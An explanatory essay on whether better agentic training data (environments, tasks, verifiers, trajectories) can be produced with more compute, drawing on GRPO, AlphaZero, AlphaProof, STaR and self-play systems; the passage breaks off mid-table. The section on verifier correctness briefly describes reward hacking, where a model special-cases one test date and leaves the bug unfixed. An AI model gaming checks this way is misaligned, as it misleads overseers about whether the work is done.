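# Does the quality of agentic training data reduce to compute?

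## What agentic training data consists of, and what "reduces to compute" could mean

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers train agents largely through practice. They give the model a task in a software environment, score the attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make whatever worked more likely. They also train models to imitate records of successful attempts. "Agentic training data" covers the environments, tasks and scoring programs as well as these records. People disagree about whether enough computing power could produce all of it or whether some has to come from experts and real workplaces.

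The answer matters for a compute cap, which is a legal or treaty limit on the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or on the hardware available for training. If making better environments only takes more computation, a cap that counted that computation would limit them too. But if better environments come mostly from experts and workplaces, a lab could stay under the cap and keep improving its agents by buying better tasks.

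### One bug, from report to training data

The following example is invented, but coding tasks like it are common in agent training. A user of an open-source date library adds one year to 29 February 2024, and the program crashes because there is no 29 February 2025. She reports the bug. A maintainer decides that the right answer is 28 February, rewrites the function, and adds a test that checks for that answer. Later, an AI developer finds the change and restores the library to its state just before the fix.

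The *environment* is the setting in which the agent acts. Here it is a container, an isolated and disposable copy of an operating system, with the rewound library, a command line and the other packages the library needs to run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward, and a rule for what the agent observes. In the date library example, the state is everything on the container's disk and in its memory, an action is a command or an edit, and the observation is whatever text the command prints. The agent never sees the whole state, so it has to search for the bug.

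A *task* combines an instruction to carry out in the environment ("adding a year to 29 February crashes; fix it") with a *verifier*, the program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier here runs the maintainer's new test, which failed before the fix and should now pass, and the library's older tests, which should still pass. *Agent-RLVR* (2025), a paper on training software agents, uses the same division into issue description, codebase, container and tests.

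A *rollout* is one attempt by a model at the task. The model might search for the function, open the file, reproduce the crash, change four lines, run the tests and submit. The *trajectory* is the record of every step, command and output in the rollout. A good trajectory can also serve as an example for other models to imitate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that training on such examples is practical where good trajectories are easy to get and a reliable verifier is hard to build.

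Much of this came from people who had no thought of training an AI:

| Part | In the date library | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The library itself | Programmers |
| Bug | The crash on 29 February | Programmers, by accident |
| Instruction | The bug report | The user, perhaps with a model's rewrite |
| Judgment | This bug is worth fixing, and 28 February is right | The user and the maintainer |
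| Verifier | The new test and the old ones | People wrote the tests; a machine runs them |
| Container | The packages and settings that let old code run | Engineers or AI agents |
| Rollouts, trajectories, scores | Each attempt and its result | A machine |

Machines now generate some parts of agentic training data that people used to write. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first public training environment to combine real GitHub issues with runnable tests. A few months later, *R2E-Gym* (2025) identified the reliance on human-written issues and tests as a limitation and generated its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that turn code changes mined from repositories into runnable tasks, and a judging model that checks whether the tests enforce the behaviour the task asks for. These tasks still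 start from changes that programmers made for their own reasons.

Tasks that come from humans can also be flawed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that raw issue text is often vague, incomplete or inconsistent with the change that programmers eventually merged. The user of the date library reported a crash but didn't ask for 28 February, so a model that fixes the crash by returning 1 March still fails the test. A person or a model has to add the missing requirement to the task. The KAT-Coder team also removes the repository's history, because it may contain the maintainer's fix, which the agent could copy.

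### Why some tasks teach nothing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards means training on scores from an automatic check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A lone 1 or 0 gives no standard of comparison. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

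advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes the steps of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps of those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model tries the leap-day bug eight times and passes twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had passed, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) states that identical rewards yield no learning signal.

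The *pass rate* p is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The positive advantages in a group of N attempts add up to N√(p(1 − p)), so their total rises and falls with the variance. For eight attempts, the total is 4 when half pass, about 2.6 when one passes, and zero when none or all pass. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, under some simplifying approximations, that the training update is also largest when outcomes within the group are most uncertain.

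This wastes a lot of computation in practice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, trained two models on software tasks with eight rollouts per task and 64 tasks per batch, and discarded every group in which all attempts passed or all failed. With the ordinary recipe, an average of 26 groups per batch remained for the smaller model and 31 for the larger, so more than half of the groups contributed nothing to training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a higher share of all-fail problems scored worse in relative terms (a correlation of −0.86). But a weaker model also fails more problems outright, so this correlation can't show by itself how much harm groups with uniform results do.

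More compute can make some hard tasks usable. If a task has pass rate p, the chance that a group of N rollouts contains at least one pass and one fail is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a 2% pass rate, that is about 15% with eight rollouts and 73% with 64. This fits Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. If the pass rate is exactly zero, extra rollouts don't help. They also don't show whether a task is very hard or impossible, which is why one founder wanted a second person to solve such a task blind before trusting it.

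A task can have a pass rate near one half and still be a bad task. Suppose nobody added the missing sentence to the leap-day report, and the model returns 28 February in half its rollouts and 1 March in the other half. The variance is at its maximum, but the model is learning to guess one maintainer's preference. Zhu and colleagues treat 50% as a target for the strength of the signal and don't claim that it makes the best curriculum.

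### Four meanings of "quality"

Li and colleagues sort the checks on environments into those for correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. They find that researchers have developed the checks for correctness fairly well and neglected the other three. From here on, "quality" refers to these four properties, with small changes of wording.

*A correct verifier* accepts the attempts that solve the task and rejects the rest. If the instruction didn't say which date to use, the test for 28 February wrongly rejects 1 March, which is also a reasonable answer. The test also wrongly accepts code in which the model handles 29 February 2024 as a special case and leaves every other leap day broken. This is reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to it first among the marks of a good environment. Passing tests is also a low standard. One researcher told Barber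 and Denain that many solutions pass, but some are plainly better engineered than others.

*Suitable difficulty* depends on both the task and the model. One model may fix the leap-day bug in 30% of attempts and its successor in 100%, so a set of tasks becomes less useful as training improves the model. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the 0% tasks to become learnable later, and dropping tasks when their success rate reaches around 70%.

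*Variety* is a property of the whole collection of tasks. A thousand leap-day bugs in a thousand date libraries could each have a sound verifier and a suitable pass rate, but an agent trained on them would mainly learn to fix leap-day bugs. The Beam team limited repeated variants of the same underlying change, apparently for this reason.

*Resemblance to the intended work* is the hardest of these to judge from inside a container. Besides repairing functions, a maintainer reads forty reports, decides which three matter, asks users what they expected, and deals with any problems the change causes. Coding environments have started to include more of the tools used in this work, such as issue trackers and code editors. Outside coding, a lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about hastily generated website clones that were too buggy to be useful.

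*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead divides the subject into quantity, quality and coverage. "Coverage" concerns skills missing from the existing data, and it overlaps with both variety and resemblance.

The four should be kept apart because compute may not help with all of them equally. Measuring difficulty takes little more than rollouts. The Beam team, for example, removed the tasks that a reference model solved reliably. But no number of rollouts will show whether users of the date library would prefer 28 February or 1 March.

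### Three claims about compute

"It all comes down to compute" can mean at least three things. *Full replacement* is the claim that enough compute can stand in for every human or real-world input. On this view, a model could have written the date library, planted a bug worth fixing, chosen 28 February and written the test, and an agent trained on the result would be no worse. *Partial replacement* is the claim that a measurable amount of compute can stand in for some of the inputs. For example, a model might build the container and clarify the bug report, while people still supply the code and the decision. The *accounting claim* is only that compute makes up most of what a lab spends.

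The accounting claim looks true. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and compare it with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions a year, against tens of billions for compute. The gap probably narrows if data spending includes staff time and the compute used to make data, which some guesses put at a fifth of all compute. Compute spending is so much larger partly because of the training method. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns something from every token (a word or piece of a word), but Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take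 thousands or even millions of tokens to produce a result.

Compute's large share of the cost does not show that it can fully replace expert work. Suppose a lab spends nine dollars on compute for every dollar on expert work. The two might only work in fixed proportions, so that doubling the compute without new tasks adds nothing. Or output might grow as C^0.9 × H^0.1, where C is compute and H is expert work. The lab could then halve the expert work and make up for it with about 8% more compute, but with no expert work the output would be zero, however large C became. Compute could not fully replace expert work in either case. If anything, the dollar still spent on experts is weak evidence against full replacement at today's prices, since a lab that could replace them for less would presumably have done so.

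Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should spend more on people because they spend so much on compute. They regard data and compute as complements. If a lab will spend about $2,400 on compute for a task over its lifetime, a badly made task wastes that money, so careful expert work is worth paying for. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it does assume that cheap generated tasks will stay worse than expert ones, which advocates of replacement deny.

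Hardly anyone argues that compute can entirely replace human data and real deployment. *AI 2027* comes closest. In this widely read scenario, AI systems automate AI research and then generate the data and environments for their successors, though in Transformer's retelling a small amount of human data or real deployment is still needed as a check. Tom Davidson of Forethought is similarly optimistic that AI can learn mostly from digital environments. Erdil and colleagues take the opposing side, as do Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI labs, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. McIntyre told Transformer that a shortage of experts slows the work, and Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert trajectories in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes furthest, arguing that for most kinds of work the practice data don't exist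 and no simulation can supply them, because they arise only when an agent deals with real customers and rivals. Forethought's essay takes the third position, that human-derived data matter now and losing them will slow progress without stopping it. Its disagreement with Reed is largely about how efficiently a future system could learn. Forethought expects a learner that needs no more examples than a person does, and thinks it could gather them within months. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learner in a data centre without a varied supply of real problems to test it on.

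## Search: spending compute to find good trajectories and training on them

The oldest evidence that compute can replace human data comes from board games, where programs became stronger than any person without training on human games. They did this through *search distillation*, which means using compute to search at length for good moves and then training a network to find those moves without the search. Developers now use the same idea to produce trajectories for language models.

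### A student that improves its own teacher

A network that only imitates an expert has no way to become much better than the expert. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, got around this with expert iteration, a method in which the expert improves along with its student. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The student is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The expert is a tree search, which tries out many continuations before it picks one. Each round has four steps:

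1. The network plays against itself, and the program saves positions from these games.
2. In each saved position, the tree search runs 10,000 simulated continuations and counts how often it tried each move.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict those counts.
4. The improved network guides the next search, so the search gets stronger too.

The search can outplay the network that guides it because the rules of Hex determine who won each simulated game. In choosing which move to try next, the search favours moves that have won often so far, and adds a bonus proportional to P/(n + 1), where P is the probability the network gives the move and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. After 99 tries the bonus has shrunk to a hundredth of its starting value, and the choice depends mainly on the simulation results. The network's guidance still helps, since the guided search won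 97% of its games against the plain search, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

The counts also make a better training target than the chosen move alone. Suppose the search tried one move 6,000 times, a second 3,500 times and all the others 500 times combined. The target is then 60%, 35% and 5%, so the network learns that the second move was nearly as good. A network that learned from counts was about 50 Elo points stronger than one that learned only the top move, so it would win about 57% of games between them.

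Later networks comfortably beat the full search from earlier in training. The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with a hand-made theorem prover, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues couldn't get a copy of MoHex 2.0, a stronger version, to play against, and they don't claim to have beaten the best Hex program.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which runs this kind of loop on a far larger scale. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move (**p**) and a forecast of the result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search with 800 simulations per move turns these into improved move probabilities (**π**). The program plays the game to the end, and the rules give the actual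 result (z). Training then minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. If the search gave three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and the network gave them 20%, 50% and 30%, the term is about 1.29. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the network matched the search. The third term penalises large network weights (θ), and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty. The formula uses no human judgment of positions, because **π** comes from the search and z from the rules.

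In systems that train on games they generate, most of the training compute goes into making the data. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. The two kinds of chip aren't directly comparable, but the imbalance is clear. *Thinking Fast and Slow* also reports that creating datasets took most of the run time, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) leaves the training steps out of its compute totals because they need so much less compute than generating the games.

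AlphaZero used its compute to play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of the 100 games in their match. During training it also found the 12 openings that people play most often, which human players had worked out over centuries. For chess games and chess knowledge, then, the claim that compute can fully replace human data held up.

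### How much search training can save

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours in all, and then varied how much search each model did when it played. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute let a model reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search, and this trade-off held until the model was hardly searching at all.

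Jones expected search during play to take much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. His explanation is that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that may come up. Training is therefore worthwhile when a lab will spread its compute over enough uses of the model.

The compute needed for perfect play also rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board, a common tournament size, would need about 2,400 times as much compute as a 9×9 board. Perfect rules made it possible to generate the data, but larger boards still required much more compute. Jones warned that such smooth trends might be peculiar to Hex, and these are small models from 2021, so the exact ratios probably don't carry over to language models.

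### Sampling instead of a tree

Language models can use a simpler kind of search: attempt a problem and keep the attempts that work. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and had the new model attempt the questions again. They repeated this until performance levelled off.

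STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained directly on the answers. A model of the same size as STaR's, trained on the answers alone, scored 12.5 percentage points lower than STaR. STaR turned ten examples of human reasoning into thousands, although the 9,741 training questions and their answers still came from people. The filter checked only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer could get through. How much such errors matter depends on the verifier, which a later section covers.

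Zelikman and colleagues show that training only on successful attempts approximates reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. Failed attempts contribute nothing, unlike in GRPO. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a later version that generates a whole batch of attempts with a fixed model before any training, which is easier to run with large models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises another, V-STaR, which also uses the failures by training a verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

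STaR stalled once the model had no new successes to learn from. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This sped up learning on addition, where the untrained model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. The method only works when somebody already has the answer. For the leap-day bug, the model would see the maintainer's fix and be asked for a trajectory that arrives at it. It might then write a trajectory that goes straight to the right function, which would teach little about how to find a bug.

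### AlphaProof: the same loop with a tool

In STaR the model only writes text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats agents' trajectories as a different kind of data, which a model collects by acting in an environment and observing the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines that kind of data with AlphaZero's search. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step of a proof. The agent sees what it still has to prove, enters a command called a tactic, and reads Lean's response.

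Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, began with a good deal of human material. They trained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. They also needed a set of problems to start from, because mathematics has no single starting position as chess does. They used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.

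Many of the translations may have been wrong. That would ruin a normal dataset, but it did little harm here because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that the agent can try to prove or disprove. For each attempt, the system chose at random whether to prove or disprove the statement, ran a tree search guided by the network, and trained the network on every proof or disproof that Lean accepted. The human-written problems supplied variety, but the system didn't need their original answers.

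This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or roughly a minute and a half on one chip per statement. The effect was the same as the one Jones saw in Hex, but stronger. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more search.

More compute at the time of solving helped further:

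| Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.) The bottom row used 360,000 times as much compute per problem as the top one. In the rows with extra training, a model wrote many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before it returned to the original. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, with two to three days of extra training on each. The two it didn't solve were both combinatorics. Together with a separate geometry system, it achieved a silver-medal score.

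AlphaProof is good evidence that compute can partly replace human input. It is an agent that works through a tool, and it used compute to produce proofs far beyond the ones its network had learned to imitate. But humans contributed much more than in chess, and Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics often requires new ones.

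### The price of one accepted trajectory

Outside games and proofs, agents mostly rely on sampling whole attempts. The average cost of one success is then easy to work out:

cost per accepted trajectory = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ pass rate

Suppose an attempt takes 50,000 tokens, at an illustrative price of $15 per million. Each attempt then costs 75 cents. If 1% of attempts pass, one accepted trajectory takes 100 attempts on average, which use 5 million tokens and cost $75.

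| Pass rate | Average attempts per success | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100,000 | $1.50 |
| 10% | 10 | 500,000 | $7.50 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 million | $75 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 million | $750 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 500 million | $7,500 |
| 0% | no success | no limit | no limit |

These are averages, and luck matters when the pass rate is low. At a 1% pass rate, 100 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a lab would need about 300 attempts, which would cost about $225.

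Training on the first successes can make later ones cheaper. If it raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%, the next successful trajectory costs $7.50 instead of $75, which is how the loop pays for itself. But the savings come on tasks the model can already do sometimes. A lab that runs 100 attempts on every task will collect about 50 successful trajectories from a task with a 50% pass rate and about one from a task with a 1% pass rate. Unless the lab corrects for this, its dataset will consist mostly of tasks that are easy for the model.

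A run of failures doesn't show whether a task is very hard or impossible, so a lab also has to decide when to stop. A thousand failures in a row would cost $750 and still be consistent with a pass rate of about 0.3%. In AlphaProof's training, Hubert and colleagues used a scheduling program that gave each attempt an adaptive compute budget. An attempt that used up its budget without a proof or disproof timed out, and some statements were still undecided when training finished.

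Tree search can use much less compute than sampling whole attempts when a program can check intermediate steps. For example, if a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the pass rate is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A success then takes about 87 full attempts on average, or more than 1,700 steps. If a program could flag each mistake immediately and let the model retry that step, a success would take 25 steps on average.

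Lean comes fairly close to this. It rejects invalid tactics at once, and AlphaProof can save any state of a proof and return to it. A valid tactic can still lead nowhere, so the network also has to estimate how hard the rest of the proof will be. Searching is less convenient in a software container. A program can save a copy of the disk and go back to it, but the maintainer's test passes only once the whole fix is in place, so the agent gets no credit for a partial step such as opening the right file. In a live workplace, the agent may not be able to go back at all, for instance after it has emailed a customer.

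### What the rules supplied

AlphaZero could start from random play because it played against itself. When two equally bad players meet, one usually wins, and the result gives some information about which moves were better. A model that edits code at random will never fix the leap-day bug, so it has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof had the same problem with proofs, which is one reason it needed 300,000 human proof steps before it could learn from its own search.

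The rules of the game had several other uses. Silver and colleagues list what they gave AlphaZero, and the main item is "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The program used the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it, so the simulations were exact and the verifier made no errors. The rules also defined the goal, since checkmate is what a chess player wants to achieve.

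Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found a similar pattern. Self-improvement has worked best with formal checkers such as Lean and worst when the only check was the model's own evaluation of its output. This is their reading of the literature, not a measured correlation, but it fits the cases here. They add that a checker, however good, can't be used to decide which problems are worth working on.

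People also had to create the rules and the checker, but only once. The same few pages of chess rules scored all 44 million games, and the same Lean software checked attempts at 80 million statements, so the human work per trajectory was close to zero. The maintainer's test for 28 February scores only one task, so the next bug in the date library needs another test, and somebody or something has to decide the right answer.

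## Self-play: models that set and solve their own problems

In self-play for language models, researchers try to have a model produce its own tasks, as AlphaZero produced its own practice games. The model sets problems as the *proposer* and answers them as the *solver*. This works most easily when a computer can calculate the correct answers, so that no person has to decide them.

### Problems made from programs

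*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both proposes and solves the problems. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. As proposer, the model writes the program and picks the input, and Python runs the program to get the output.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that drops the even numbers from a list and adds up the rest, and picks the input [3, 4, 7]. Python returns 10. The system turns material like this into three types of problem:

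- *Deduction*: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output (10).
- *Abduction*: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. [3, 4, 7] is right, but so is [1, 9]. Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests and accepts anything that gives 10.
- *Induction*: the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The proposer makes up the inputs for a program it wrote earlier. The solver sees only half of the pairs and has to get the others right too, so it can't pass by listing the examples it saw.

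Python also checks each proposal before the solver sees it. The program has to run without an error, return something, and give the same output when run again. It can't use any module on a banned list, which covers random numbers, various system functions, and Python's own date and calendar modules, so a leap-day bug in code that relied on those date and calendar modules could never have come up.

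Valid problems go into a growing store. Whenever the proposer writes a new program, its prompt includes six earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The untrained model filled the store at the start, working from one example program that returned its input. Zhao and colleagues think the model could have started without that example.

### Rewarding the proposer for useful difficulty

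A proposer with no incentive might set nothing but trivial problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the solver attempt each new problem eight times, and based the proposer's reward on the pass rate:

proposer reward = 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − pass rate

The formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always fails, but it relies on a rough estimate of the pass rate from only eight attempts. If the true pass rate is 10%, the solver will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. For a true pass rate p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

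| True pass rate | Reward by the formula | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds 26% of the time. So the reward favours problems somewhat harder than those solved 50% of the time, where pass-or-fail scores vary most.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, and either role loses points for a response in the wrong format. Training then updates the shared model on both roles at once. A reward of 0.5 may be good for a proposer but poor for a solver, so training compares each reward only with the average for the same role and problem type.

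### How well it worked

The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4 points across coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that Zhao and colleagues compared it with. That earlier model had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems in mathematics and science. The gain over the starting model grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both started at about 40 points, so a lower starting score doesn't explain the larger model's bigger gain.

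The 1.8-point lead is less impressive than it looks, because the winning model started from a version of the open Qwen2.5 model with extra pretraining on code, while its rival started from the general version. When Zhao and colleagues ran self-play from the general version, it scored 46.8 points, against the rival's 48.6. Human-curated problems also did slightly better with Llama 3.1, another open model (20.5 against 19.2). Among models that started from the code version, self-play scored 50.4, against 44.3 for the best alternative. Most of the rivals had also trained on only one of the two subjects in the average. In mathematics alone, the best of them scored 45.8, against 39.1 for the winning self-play model. Overall, self-made problems seem to have been about as useful as the human-curated sets of the time, which is still surprising for a system that received none of them.

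The improvement was mostly in mathematics, even though all the training problems were about code. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose by 22.8 points and the coding average by 3.6. Training may partly have brought out skills the starting model already had, which a later section examines.

### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that people supplied no problems or answers for this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and what it had learned affected the outcome. The code version of the 7-billion-parameter model began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Llama 3.1, which started much weaker, gained only 3.2 points overall.

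People also built the Python interpreter, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three types of problem, wrote the prompts and drew up the banned list. Their experiments on the general 7-billion-parameter model suggest that these choices mattered. Using only deduction problems lowered the final score by 3.5 points, while prompting the proposer without training it lowered the score by only 1.4. Including all three types of problem therefore raised the score more than training the proposer did.

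Without outside material, which researchers call a *seed*, a model also tends to propose whatever its pretraining makes likely. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several leading models to write 1,000 requests each without examples, and the resulting collections differed markedly. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The most varied model scored 12.0 without examples. When the prompts drew on a whole set of human-written examples, the score rose to 29.1, above the 20.0 of the examples themselves. These were general requests rather than tasks for agents, and a varied collection isn't necessarily useful, but the result suggests that a small amount of human material can add a lot of variety.

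### Breaking real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) find it implausible that a model could learn software engineering with nearly zero external data. They argue that a person given only a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would never discover what real codebases contain. Their system therefore starts from real repositories, each in a container with the packages it needs. It gets no bug reports, list of tests or instructions for running them.

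A round of self-play goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and writes a script that does so.
2. It breaks the code, by deleting parts of it or by undoing changes that programmers made in the past.
3. It deletes or weakens the tests that would catch the damage.
4. A program checks that the chosen tests passed before the damage, that enough of them now fail, and that every damaged file contributes to the failures.
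5. As solver, the model receives the broken code, along with the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. It succeeds if all the original tests pass again.

In the date library, the proposer might delete the lines that handle 29 February and the maintainer's test for them. The solver would see the deleted test and have to write code that returns 28 February. Nobody wrote a new task, but the right answer is still the one the maintainer chose. The checks accept only test files that were already in the repository, so the method needs repositories with working tests, though nobody has to identify those tests. This is an example of *grounding*, tying tasks or rewards to something outside the model.

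When a repair fails, the system can give the failed version to the solver as a new bug. Such bugs look more like programmers' mistakes than a missing block of code does. Wei and colleagues stop after one round because further rounds would probably repeat existing bugs.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, 448 of which only generated attempts. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They trained a comparison model in the same containers with the same settings, but gave it human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher than the comparison model on both benchmarks throughout training.

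This result is probably the best evidence so far that self-play can match human-written tasks for agents. The self-play model led even though the benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language, and only the comparison model had trained on such descriptions. But training lasted only 150 steps, and Wei and colleagues report noise of around two points in one of the benchmarks, so the lead may not hold over a longer run.

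The quality of the bugs depended on human material as well. When prompted only to create a bug, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least. Deleting whole sections of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. Those reversals can bring back bugs that programmers had once found and fixed.

The proposer's reward has the same form as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The proposer gets 1 − 1.8 × the solver's pass rate for a valid bug, or −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes it, and −1 for an invalid bug. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer for any valid bug, whatever its difficulty, worked almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information about what makes a bug hard. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs improved less, so a steady supply of new bugs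 did help. In both systems, then, most of the benefit seems to come from practising on new problems with reliable checks, and learning to aim at the right difficulty has added little so far.

### Trying a task before setting it

Unlike repositories, office and shopping apps usually don't come with tests. A proposer also can't tell from the opening screen which tasks are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it.

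One example comes from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The proposer logs in to the simulated Spotify, looks through the user's liked songs, creates a playlist and adds four songs. It then writes an instruction that gives the playlist's title and names the songs. The system records how the app's data changed, resets everything, and gives the solver only the instruction. The solver succeeds if it leaves the app's data in the same state as the proposer did. The task must be possible, since the proposer has already reached that state.

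This check depends on a precise instruction. If the proposer had asked for "a few sad songs", the solver could choose four suitable ones and still fail. A filter rejects a task that names an app or object the proposer never touched, but it doesn't test whether the wording allows other reasonable answers.

The proposer can also save states along the way as subtasks. If a task has three subtasks and a failed attempt completes one, the attempt earns a third of a point. This helps with hard tasks, because the model can still learn from a group of failed attempts if some got further than others.

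The proposer's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. This is highest, at 1, when the solver passes half the time, and 0 when it always or never passes. The proposer also receives 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action, which in AppWorld means each app the task uses. These bonuses can outweigh the difficulty reward. A valid task with three subtasks in two apps adds 1.5, even if the solver never completes it.

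Liu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on each environment's full set of human-written training tasks. Besides AppWorld, they used ALFWorld, a household described in text, and ScienceWorld, a text-based world for science experiments. The figures are percentages of test tasks completed:

| Training | AppWorld (30B model) | ALFWorld (4B model) | ScienceWorld (4B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
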